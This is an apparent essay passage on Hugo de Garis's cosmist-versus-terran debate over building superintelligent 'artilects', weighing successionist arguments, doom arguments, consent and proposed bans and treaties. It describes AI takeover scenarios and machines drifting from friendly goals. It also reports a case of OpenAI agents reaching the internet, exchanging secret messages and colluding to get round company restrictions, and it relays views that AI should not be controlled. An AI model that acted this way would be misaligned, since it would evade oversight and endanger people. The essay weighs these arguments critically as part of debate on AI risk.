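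A calculation in the manuscript provides a better defence of the number, although he used it only to convey how powerful an artilect would be. A brain that handles 10¹⁶ bits per second processes about 10²⁵ bits in eighty years, or 2.5 billion seconds. An asteroid-sized artilect switching 10⁵⁵ bits per second could therefore process the equivalent of 10³⁰ human lives every second. If each of those were a life somebody enjoyed, the machine would contain more happiness in a moment than there has been in all of human history. Anyone who thinks happy lives are good, and that more of them are better, would have to take the claim seriously.

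However, de Garis did not expect artilects to spend their time this way. He imagined them experimenting on their own circuits and thinking thoughts that people can't conceive of. A machine may also process as much information as 10³⁰ people without being conscious or enjoying anything. If artilects feel nothing, they might still make discoveries and compose symphonies, but once they had killed the people, no one would be left to understand the discoveries or hear the music. If only conscious lives have value, such a machine would be worth nothing in itself, however intelligent it was.

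De Garis expected artilects to be conscious because he expected engineers to copy the brain. One of his correspondents suggested putting each machine in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognised itself. De Garis replied that many cosmists would call this murder, and accused the correspondent of ignoring "silicon rights". But neither had a test for feeling. A fairly simple program could match a camera image to a description of its own casing, and a creature might feel pain without knowing what it looked like.

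The calculation favours the gamble even if artilects are unlikely to be conscious. If there were only one chance in a million that an artilect would feel anything, its expected worth would fall from 10²⁴ to 10¹⁸ lives, which is still more than a hundred million times the population of the Earth. By the same method, a stranger who promised to create a trillion trillion happy lives in exchange for a city should be given the city if there were even the faintest chance that he was telling the truth. Philosophers call this willingness to stake everything on a tiny chance of a vast reward "fanaticism". Some accept it because every rule that avoids it also has strange results. But nobody runs a country or a household this way, and it would be odd to decide whether to risk the human species this way.

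The sum also counts everything an artilect might do but only the people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ biological humans at a time. If each lived for a century, that would amount to 10²⁴ lives over a thousand years, which is what de Garis's cosmists think an artilect is worth. People may never settle other galaxies, but asteroid-sized minds are no less speculative, and the comparison is no longer lopsided if both futures count.

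Bostrom concluded that settling the universe safely matters more than settling it quickly. If the universe could hold so many good lives, every second of delay wastes an enormous number of them. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a century wastes only a minute fraction of the available time, while a disaster that wipes out humanity and leaves nothing in its place wastes all of it. By his calculation, reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

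The same reasoning applies to artilects. Suppose a good civilisation of artilects would last a billion years, and building them now has an even chance of producing one. Waiting a hundred years would lose one ten-millionth of the benefit. The wait would be worthwhile if the extra century of research raised the chance of success from 50 percent to just over 50.000005 percent. The larger and longer-lasting the benefit, the more the chance of success matters compared with how soon the artilects are built.

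A cosmist could resist this in two ways. They could say that the delay might never end, because a ban could become permanent or a nuclear war could come first. This risk is real, and the calculation has to include it as a lower chance of success after waiting. They could also say that every artilect is a success, including one that kills us, so there is nothing to get right. De Garis often wrote as if he believed this, but if people are too dumb to know what artilects would create, as he said, they can't know that one artilect would be as good as another.

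He did not fully trust his own figures either. If he had, weighing a trillion trillion trillion lives against a few billion should have posed no dilemma. Elsewhere in the manuscript, he said that he was "certainly not" the kind of extremist who would calmly sacrifice a billion people for one advanced artilect. He also asked himself whether he would continue if he knew that his research would lead to billions of deaths. He wrote that his cold, cosmist side would go ahead, but that as a human being he found the idea "totally repulsive", and he concluded that he would have to live with the dilemma.

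### Machines as heirs

Replacement by our own creations may seem less terrible than replacement by strangers. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in *Mind Children* (1988). People pass on their genes, he said, and also their culture, which they keep in their brains, their libraries and, increasingly, their computers. Genes survive in a person's children and relatives, but too much of what the person has learned dies with the body. Machines already do a growing share of the work of maintaining culture. Once they can repair, copy and improve themselves, he argued, culture will no longer need human bodies and DNA will be "out of a job".

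Moravec predicted that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and said that this was "not oblivion". If what matters about humanity is its mind and culture, and machines can carry both further than people can, then humanity survives in them much as a family survives in its children. He also believed that machines would become conscious. Without consciousness, they would preserve human culture but not experience it. He saw the beginnings of awareness in robots that kept an internal model of their surroundings, and expected it to grow into something comparable to human consciousness.

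Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a Turing Award winner, gave a newer version in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He sees four stages in the history of the universe: dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designers will understand artificial minds, so they will be able to change them much faster. Sutton thinks we should be proud of this transition. He says we can regard the machines as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say that they are not us and be horrified. He finds it interesting that this feels to him like a choice.

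He also told the *Wall Street Journal*, as Landymore reports, that people discussing AI assume they should be able to control it. He said parents wouldn't want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. But parents can do without one because a child grows up to be one person among billions, and other people can restrain adults who do harm, in prison if necessary. If a child were likely to become strong enough to kill everyone, the neighbours would certainly want a button, and the parents might well want one too.

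Sutton's distinction between replication and design also weakens the comparison with parenthood. Parents do not choose their child's character, which is one reason nobody imprisons them for the child's crimes. Someone who designs a mind and understands how it works has no such excuse. De Garis thought engineers would never understand evolved circuits. If engineers don't understand a machine they have built, it isn't designed in Sutton's sense, and they have less reason to trust it.

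Artilects also differ from children in that they could kill people who would otherwise have gone on living, whereas parents grow old and die whether or not they have a family. And a couple decides for themselves to have a child, but whoever builds an artilect makes the decision for eight billion people, many of whom would have said no.

Patel raised a different problem, that kinship doesn't guarantee anything good. The Nazis were human, yet people would be alarmed to hand power to the next generation if they knew it would be Nazi. He suggested that people treat AI as good parents treat their children. Such parents don't plan a child's career, but they try to raise someone who is honest and refuses to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said people can still give their children a good education. Sutton then said that change should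 be voluntary, not imposed. A terran could agree, because if that were a firm condition, nobody could replace people without their consent.

The heirs argument is partly sound. It gives us a reason to have heirs ready when humanity dies out, but not to hasten our extinction. Adoptive parents and teachers care about what becomes of people who carry none of their genes, and many people hope their language or life's work will outlast them. Sutton observes that most species go extinct. If humanity were dying out for reasons unrelated to the machines, it would be better to leave behind conscious machines that remembered us than to leave nothing.

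Other enthusiasts for AI think it is a mistake to favour people at all. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told the *Journal* that a small but influential group in the field regards the preference for people over AI as a "reprehensible mind virus". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. This view fits badly with the heirs argument, since pride in one's own offspring is a preference too. Impartiality does not lead to extinction either, because giving a machine's interests the same weight as a human being's would still forbid the machine to kill people.

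### Whether anyone could stop

De Garis called his arguments from profit and military rivalry "passive", because these pressures would drive the work forward even if no cosmist argued for it. He foresaw companies selling conversational computers, household robots and teaching machines to nearly everyone, until millions of jobs depended on making the next model a little smarter. He expected that the people in charge would not give that up to calm the terrans. He had met such people at the World Economic Forum in Davos and thought them "mountains of ego". In his essay for Kurzweil's website, he predicted that the world would be spending hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-like computers within ten to twenty years. That was far too high, since the whole world economy was only about a hundred trillion dollars in 2021, but he was right that people would want to talk to their computers.

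He thought the military pressure from the rivalry between the United States and China would be even stronger. He expected governments to keep developing robot soldiers and machines that plan wars, in secret if the public objected.

De Garis's argument from curiosity begins with evolution. Apes and early humans who explored their surroundings learned faster and survived more often, so people have inherited an urge to go beyond what they know. He suggests that they will build artilects for the same reason Edmund Hillary climbed Everest. He adds that once the world is rich and at peace, people will be bored and need a new goal. But most people have never tried to climb Everest, and Hillary risked only his own party. De Garis concedes that curiosity can kill. He writes that somebody had to be the first to find out that arsenic is poisonous, and that the neighbours learned from that death. If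 artilects turn out to be deadly, they may leave no survivors to learn from the mistake.

Sutton argues that either AI or humans with augmented minds will inevitably succeed us. He reasons that no government or organisation can decide for the whole of humanity, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. His conclusion doesn't necessarily imply human extinction, because augmented people might still count as people.

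Even if the forecast is right, it does not show that anyone should build artilects. People will almost certainly commit murders next year, but that does not justify murder. De Garis recognised this distinction and ended his chapter on technology by remarking that "can does not imply ought". Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but still wanted to steer the outcome. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, describes people as rushing recklessly towards superintelligence, but also says that it probably cannot be delayed.

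Inevitability would still affect what people should do. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if artilects are inevitable, terrans would do better to make them safe than to campaign for a ban. An engineer might also argue that refusing to work on them is pointless because somebody else will take the job. This is a fair excuse for someone whose work changes neither the date nor the result. It is a weaker excuse for de Garis, who described himself as the planet's "pioneering brain builder". And if every engineer uses it, together they will build the machines they each call unavoidable.

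The forecast is far from certain. Governments have sometimes agreed to give up a technology without a world government to force them. In 1987, for example, they agreed to start phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. One of de Garis's correspondents mentioned that several nations were calling for a ban on cloning research. Many countries later outlawed the cloning of babies, and nobody has yet publicly shown a cloned child. Neither case is very similar to that of superintelligent machines, because the ozone chemicals had substitutes and cloned babies offer no advantage in war.

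AI companies have shown a little restraint. In April 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic was so worried by its Mythos model's hacking ability that it delayed the general release and gave the model only to selected corporations, so they could prepare defences. In June it proposed a mechanism for monitoring and enforcing an optional pause in AI development. *AI and Its Discontents* describes the proposal as hopelessly small for the danger. Holding back a finished model is much easier than not building it. Still, the company delayed a product it could have sold, so commercial pressure doesn't settle every decision.

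De Garis never quite decided whether the rise of the artilect was inevitable. In the essay for Kurzweil's website he said it "probably" was, yet he also wanted humanity to have the chance to stop it, which would be meaningless if nobody could. Moravec had a similar difficulty. In remarks to the journalist Charles Platt, collected by Elon University, he said that progress is "inflicted on people" just as evolution is, but also that he was only proposing to give people a choice. They could buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that learned, then one that claimed to be conscious, and he thought they would want each of them. But people who buy a robot to clean the floor have not agreed that robots should replace humanity, and people who never bought one would be replaced too.

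## The case against building them

De Garis did not think the terrans had a weak case, and in the 2001 manuscript he tried to argue for them as passionately as he had for the cosmists. The core of the case he gave them is short:

1. If people build artilects, nobody can be certain that the artilects won't exterminate humanity.
2. Nobody should take any risk, however small, of human extinction.
3. Therefore nobody should build artilects.

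The second premise rules out every risk of extinction, and nobody can follow such a rule. A world without artilects has its own risks, because an asteroid or a plague might kill everyone when an artilect could have prevented it. The rule would therefore forbid both building artilects and not building them. Terrans can more easily defend a weaker rule, that nobody should add much to the risk. The asteroid is a weak objection to this rule, since one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in a hundred million years, or one chance in a million per century. But terrans then have to show that artilects would be a large risk, and uncertainty alone doesn't show that.

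De Garis's terrans reply that cosmists can't realistically estimate the danger from superintelligent machines and so can't rule out that it is substantial. That is true, but the danger could also be tiny, so terrans need some reason to expect a machine to turn on people.

### Machines that nobody designed

De Garis drew one argument against building artilects from his own work breeding neural networks. A brain has far too many connections for an engineer to plan, so he expected engineers to breed artilects the same way. The test that decides which networks survive measures only what a network does. An engineer can take a finished network apart and work out, tediously, how it operates, but that won't help her predict what the next one will do in a situation the test didn't cover. Cosmists might offer to test every machine in the factory before selling it. Terrans answer that a machine as intelligent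 as a person could do harm during the test, or improve itself so fast that the engineers lost control of it.

The 1990 paper gives a further reason to doubt that a friendly machine would stay friendly. A machine that redesigns itself, which de Garis called a "Darwinian artilect", needs some standard for telling improvements from mistakes. It can judge most of its parts by how well they serve its highest goals, but if it changes those goals, it has nothing higher to judge the change by. Evolution has no higher goal either, so the only test is survival, and de Garis thought artilects might have to use that test too. Concern for people would then last only as long as it helped the machines survive, and if materials ran short, the machines might remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species. Engineers could start them off with something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid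 robots to harm people, but couldn't ensure that the machines kept those laws.

A machine that cared about people would have a reason to keep that concern, though. A mother who loves her children wouldn't take a pill that made her indifferent to them, even if it helped her live longer, because by her present standards the result would be terrible. This protects people only if the machine can predict how a change will affect its goals, and de Garis imagined random changes whose effects appear afterwards. A machine would also have a reason to keep bad goals, so a great deal depends on whether engineers can get the goals right the first time.

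Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think nobody can keep control of superhuman AI with present methods. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book of that name argues that people will lose control of such AI by default. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute, contains similar reasoning. Engineers create a modern AI by running an automatic process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, until the system's outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand.

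AIs with many different goals could score equally well in training. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this danger to the human taste for sweet and fatty foods. That taste led our ancestors to eat well because the sweet and fatty foods around them were nourishing. New technology later let people make foods such as Oreos, which satisfy the same taste without the nourishment. Similarly, an AI that is helpful today may have a goal that leads it to be helpful only while its options are few. "You don't get what you train for," he said. A superintelligence with a goal other than helpfulness might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

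De Garis mostly feared a machine that starts out friendly and drifts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear one that only ever looked friendly. But training, like his breeding of networks, selects for behaviour without explaining what happens inside, a problem he saw decades before anyone trained a large language model.

Reviewers have been hard on the book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes it for relying on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds that some of its examples don't quite make sense. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, whose author agrees with about half of the case, finds that the book claims more than it proves. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* breaks the argument into three steps: people are on the way to superhuman AI, such systems will gain great power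 over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure that they use it for good. Even if all three are true, death isn't certain, because people could get a good outcome by luck without knowing how to ensure one.

The food example has the same gap. A taste for sugar makes many people ill, but it hasn't come close to wiping out the species, and engineers can inspect what they build, a check that evolution lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that a small error in a machine's goals becomes fatal when the machine is powerful enough. This is plausible, as people drove many animals to extinction without ill will because they wanted the land. But it supports only the claim that extinction is a serious possibility, which is weaker than the claim in the book's title.

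The weaker conclusion is enough for the terrans' case. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. These are only opinions, but they come from people in the field. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million deaths on average. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

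Events in 2026 have made it harder to rely on supervision. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar listed several when they proposed a ban on superintelligence that September. According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes some of the messages, such as "We should obey collective". These prove little, since a system trained on human writing can produce dramatic sentences without meaning them, and the senator's office had every reason to choose the most alarming ones. The delay is stronger evidence, because if a company can overlook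 a thousand of its own agents for nearly two weeks, factory tests are a poor safeguard against anything cleverer. OpenAI did find out, however, and the incident did not end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues would answer that the hardest problems may appear only in machines too powerful to give anyone a second try.

### A risk that nobody agreed to

The angriest terrans in the 2001 manuscript have a different complaint, that cosmists would be gambling with other people's lives. They tell the cosmists that the risk "is not just your affair alone", and in 2008 de Garis had them call the cosmists "supremely selfish". On this view, people may risk their own lives, but no benefit, however great, entitles them to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it.

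A rule that everyone exposed to a risk must agree to it would forbid too much. Drivers, for example, put pedestrians in some danger without their consent. Societies allow driving because the danger from each trip is tiny, pedestrians use the roads too, careless drivers have to pay for the harm they do, and voters can lower the speed limit if too many people die. Artilects might meet the condition about shared benefits, but they fail the other three. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compensate or to change the rules.

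If every country held a referendum and 60 percent of the world said yes, that would settle most questions, but it might not make building artilects legitimate. Majorities don't have unlimited authority over minorities, and they may not vote to kill them. It is less clear whether they may vote to expose them to a risk of death. Governments have done this by conscripting soldiers, and those who defend conscription usually say that losing the war would be worse for the same people. A similar defence might work for artilects if humanity faced some disaster that only they could prevent. It is much harder to justify a majority risking everyone's life to become richer or learn more physics. A fair vote might therefore license a very small risk, or a larger one taken to escape something worse. Even that vote would exclude children, who would have the most years to lose.

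The argument from consent also raises a difficulty for terrans. A dying patient who hopes that a superintelligence will find a cure has not agreed to a ban, so no policy has everyone's consent. Terrans can reply that killing people is worse than failing to rescue them, which most moral traditions accept, but the patient still has a claim that it would be wrong to ignore. If the argument from consent is right, the decision does not belong to the builders, but everyone else could still decide in favor of building.

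The people building superintelligent machines currently make most of the decisions about them. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that no developer had asked humanity whether building these machines was acceptable, but that his institute had. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in the institute's poll, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure seems to come from a finding that only 5 percent supported unregulated development, but a person can want both regulation and a race. The poll also covered only Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity.

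The demand for consent applies even if nobody dies. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes AI researchers in San Francisco who hope people will survive under the rule of a benevolent machine. Teslo finds it hard to see where most of humanity would get to agree to that.

### Preferring one's own kind

Any creature that wanted to live could make the arguments so far, but terrans can also argue from human nature. De Garis expected them to appeal to an inborn fear of difference, which he thought people had inherited from ancestors who were safer if an unfamiliar animal in the cave startled them. His terrans say that the fear counts even if it has no good basis, because billions of people would have worse lives if they were afraid of the machines, and a ban would make their lives better. But de Garis also suspected that the same fear plays a part in racism. This shows the problem with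 the argument, since the people of a town may really fear their new neighbours and still be wrong to drive them out.

Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, argues from affection. In *Why I am not a successionist* (Panickssery, 2025), she writes that she would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and that she feels the same way about humanity. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a theory of value in which only biological humans count, but claims that she may still prefer humanity. She doesn't expect anyone else to prefer her family to their own, but she expects most people to want descendants.

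This appeal to loyalty doesn't dispute the cosmists' estimate of what an artilect is worth. An artilect could be worth more than any number of people, and people could still side with humanity, just as a parent wouldn't exchange their child for a stranger's child who may be more gifted. Such loyalty has limits when other lives are at stake, and few people would defend a father who let a city burn to save his son. But artilects don't exist yet, so staying loyal to people doesn't require abandoning any of them.

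Terrans can be accused of speciesism, the word Peter Singer made famous for giving a creature's interests less weight merely because of its species. Racists also talk about preferring their own kind. But preferring one's own kind can justify favouring them without justifying harm to others. Parents may spend their money on their own child's birthday and not on the neighbour's, but they may not hurt the neighbour's child to benefit theirs. Racists harm people who exist, whereas someone who declines to build an artilect harms no artilect. The charge would be much stronger if the machines already existed and could suffer. Sanders and Casar's bill would have a federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and if the machine were conscious, love of one's own kind would be a poor excuse for destroying it.

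Panickssery's weakest point is her remark that biology hardwired the preference in her. One reader replied that biology had also given him or her an urge to hurt opponents, which took hard work to overcome. An inborn feeling still needs a reason behind it. Another reader offered the reason that love of one's family, unlike an urge to hurt people, usually doesn't wreck much else that we want. The first reader objected that a world kept entirely for humans might have less happiness and less variety of thought than one shared with machines. That is a good argument for sharing, but Panickssery was objecting to machines replacing humans.

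People can also love those who aren't related to them. A commenter on *Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism* imagines someone who finds a future AI so compassionate and poetic that they choose it as their descendant and have no biological children. That person would be entitled to make this choice, but it wouldn't give the AI a claim to replace anyone else's children.

Panickssery accepts very gradual change in humanity, in which each generation comes from the last and approves of the next, as when our apelike ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with a hypothetical case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks the risk of human extinction from AI is low, but she objects to people who would welcome extinction if the successor were good enough.

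### The deaths and the missing future

Nearly everyone agrees that a machine killing eight billion people would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about how much of the harm lies in the deaths themselves. The answer affects what terrans can argue about a worthy successor.

Some people think the harm of human extinction consists entirely of the victims' pain and terror and the years they lose. On this view, killing everyone would be the largest possible massacre, but not a separate kind of evil. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that people have no duty to keep the species going, so the end of humanity would be no tragedy if everyone freely decided against having children.

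Others also count the loss of everything that would have come afterwards. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. With today's population, the last 1 percent would be 80 million people. If they survive, they can have children and rebuild, and human history may continue for hundreds of millions of years.

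The two views differ on an artilect that never hurt anybody. Suppose it used honest arguments to persuade everyone to have no children, and then kept the last generation comfortable into old age. Narveson would have no objection, but Parfit would consider it a catastrophe. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.

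A few thinkers believe that the world would be better without people. David Benatar believes this because every life contains suffering, and some environmentalists believe it because people harm other species. But Benatar wants humanity to die out by having no more children. Almost everyone who shares his hope condemns killing, so they too would side with the terrans against a machine that would kill people.

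Cosmists can reply to terrans who worry most about the missing future that artilects will be living in it. Bostrom has described the danger as the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which an artilect could continue alone. Two people might therefore sign the same petition against extinction even though one of them would be content with a future without humans. A terran can answer that the machines may feel nothing, or appeal to Panickssery's preference for a human future. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler observed that much of what people value, such as singing, friendship and family celebrations, lasts only if people carry it on. An artilect couldn't carry on human traditions such as weddings for us, even if it could finish our work in physics.

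Terrans who base their case on the deaths don't need any of this, because no successor, however magnificent, could compensate the people killed. This argument is stronger, but it leaves them with no objection to an artilect that replaces humanity gently and with everyone's agreement.

### Refusing for ever and refusing for now

The cosmists direct their charge of deicide at people who would never allow an artilect. In 1990, de Garis imagined that governments had agreed on a ban and asked whether it should last for ever, since some would call it a "crime" on a cosmic scale to hold back the next phase of evolution. A terran who wants only a delay avoids most of that charge. Bostrom reckons that even a long delay loses almost nothing compared with what a slightly better chance of a good future would gain.

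That reckoning counts everyone who might ever live. For the people alive now, delay is expensive. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, very generously, that friendly artilects would put a stop to all death as soon as they arrived. Ten years of waiting would then cost 600 million lives, so on a simple count of lives among today's eight billion people, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

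600 million ÷ 8 billion = 7.5 percentage points

If the artilects would prevent only one death in ten, the figure drops to 0.75 points. People who also count future generations should be willing to wait for a far smaller improvement. A cosmist's best argument for building soon is therefore the patients in hospital rather than the billions of years ahead.

Current proposals differ in what would bring the refusal to an end.

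| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis's strict terran | Machines above a certain level of intelligence | Never |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | No condition given |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
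| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence | When work can go on without catastrophic risk, perhaps after decades |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Development of advanced AI | When a new federal regulator has rules and reviews in place |

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, comes closest to the position of de Garis's terrans, but it has not become law. It proposes up to twenty years in prison for people who break it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Its definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, including systems far less capable than an artilect. On the day Sanders and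 Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might already count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in general. A permanent ban might therefore apply to a product already on sale.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement of October 2025 had more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Signatories disagree about whether it calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, called it only a demand for adequate safety, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause.

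Which of them is right depends on whether anyone can predict what a self-modifying machine will do. If de Garis was right that nobody can, scientists will never agree that such a machine is safe, and the prohibition will be permanent. If researchers learn to read and set a machine's goals, the prohibition could end within decades. A person who signs the statement may not know whether they are supporting a permanent prohibition or a temporary one.

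### Whether a ban could hold

In 1990 de Garis doubted that a world state strong enough to enforce a ban would exist in time, though he thought artilects were a good enough reason to set up at least a skeleton of one. The 2001 manuscript explains how a ban would fail without a world state. Japan, for example, might depend on selling intelligent machines, and it would resist a ban because it would lose its customers if Korea or China carried on. And if people could build artilects in their basements, even democracies would have to spy on their citizens "police-state like".

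Scher and colleagues have a more practical answer than a world government. Training an advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers, so inspectors can look for them. Their treaty would start with the United States and China. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

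Under the limit of sixteen H100 chips, a hobbyist could still try to build a superintelligent machine in a basement, but only slowly. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

The treaty's weak point is that engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after ten years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on better methods, much as governments restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors would then have to monitor what researchers think about as well as count chips, which revives some of de Garis's worry about spying. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty carries some risk of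 authoritarian abuse and would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. They estimate that a pause by America alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

Violations of a ban matter more to some terrans than to others. A law against murder is worth having even though people still commit murder, but a single artilect might be enough to kill everyone, so strict terrans need a ban that never fails. Those who want to wait until building is safe can accept a ban that eventually fails, provided that researchers have used the time to learn how to control artilects.

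## Proposed compromises: merging with the machines or living apart

De Garis's two camps disagree about a future in which people and artilects are separate beings on the same planet. Two compromises might give both camps most of what they want. People could turn themselves into artilects, so that the machines would have nobody to replace, or the machines could live somewhere else, so that people could keep the Earth.

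### The promise of the cyborgs

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis described movements of the late 1990s that planned to turn people first into cyborgs and then into artilects. He thought their main motive was to find out what being an artilect is like. According to his 2008 summary, some cyborgs also promised everyone else that if all human beings become artilects, there will be no terrans for the cosmists to fight.

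The promise of merging is attractive because cosmists would get their artilects and nobody would have to die. Even Panickssery, who objects to machines replacing humanity, accepts gradual change that each generation approves of. A man who had heard de Garis lecture in Melbourne suggested a gentle version, in which artilects slowly join human life until "they become us and we become them" and having a human body no longer seems very important.

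### Converting at different speeds

De Garis called this naive. He said it would work only if everyone made the change at the same rate, and he expected millions, perhaps billions, of people to refuse. Rich countries could also afford it sooner than poor ones. He thought most parents would happily remove the risk of disease from their children's genes, but few would want a child with an IQ of 220, who would be bored by them and whom they would hardly understand. An implant would create a far wider gap.

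Even if everybody eventually converted, those who started early could stay ahead. If two people with equal mental capacity convert ten years apart, and each doubles their capacity every year after converting, the first will have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the capacity of the second when the second converts. That ratio holds for as long as both keep doubling. The second person catches up only if there is an upper limit that both can reach.

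But de Garis's condition is stricter than necessary. People already differ enormously in wealth and knowledge without the strong exterminating the weak. Reading took thousands of years to spread, and those who could read often ruled those who couldn't, but they didn't wipe them out. For merging to keep the peace, the people who convert must leave the others safe. Terrans would want assurance of that, and they have no more reason to trust an artilect than a cyborg a thousand times cleverer than they are.

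De Garis found the scenario in which everyone converts "harder to judge" than his other hopeful ones, because people would see their friends benefit and might follow them. He was more worried about the years when cyborgs and unconverted people lived side by side. A cyborg with a tiny implant would look like anyone else, so terrans would never know who was still human. In 2008 he predicted that terrans would attack sooner as they saw more and more cyborgs.

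Merging also doesn't prevent anyone from building an artilect with no human part. By de Garis's figures, nerve signals travel about a million times more slowly than electronic ones, so a cyborg slowed by its human part would fall behind a purely artificial machine. Cyborgs who wanted to stay in charge would need to ban such machines and, like the terrans, find a way to enforce the ban.

### A grain of sugar

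De Garis's other objection is that a cyborg would hardly be human at all. He wrote that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. He imagined a doctor injecting a one-cubic-millimetre implant, which would assemble itself and grow connections to the neurons. The brain would then provide only about one part in 10²⁰ of the total capacity. An implant of a few cubic centimetres would fit inside the head with almost no change to the skull. At the atomic switching speeds he expected, it would handle 10³⁹ bits per second, and the brain's 10¹⁶ would be one part in 10²³ of that. He called the result an "artilect in human disguise", and expected the artilect to grow frustrated with its human body and build itself something better.

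By the same arithmetic, ten atoms, each switching 10¹⁵ times a second, would match the switching rate of the whole brain. But ten atoms can't store even a telephone number, so a share of the switching is a poor measure of how much of a mind is human. People could also add less than a cubic millimetre. De Garis conceded to a correspondent that in the early stages the human and machine parts might contribute about equally, and that "cyborg" would then be a useful word. His objection is about people who keep adding machine parts. Someone could stop at a modest improvement, but would then be among those left behind.

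### The mother and the baby

De Garis used a thought experiment to explain why terrans would find cyborgs repulsive. A young mother adds the grain of sugar to her newborn baby's brain. The child will use about a trillionth of its mental capacity for human thoughts and the rest for artilect thoughts. He wrote that she has in effect "killed" her baby, because it is no longer human.

This conclusion assumes that the baby can't survive without remaining human, and that whether it is human depends on what most of its mind is doing. Some philosophers instead think a person is a living body, so the baby would survive, just as a patient survives being fitted with a pacemaker. Others, following John Locke, think someone remains the same person as long as their later memories, wishes and character grow out of the earlier ones. On that view the baby might also survive, if the new thoughts developed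 out of its own. But a newborn has few memories or settled wishes for anything to develop from, so an adult volunteer would be a better test than de Garis's example.

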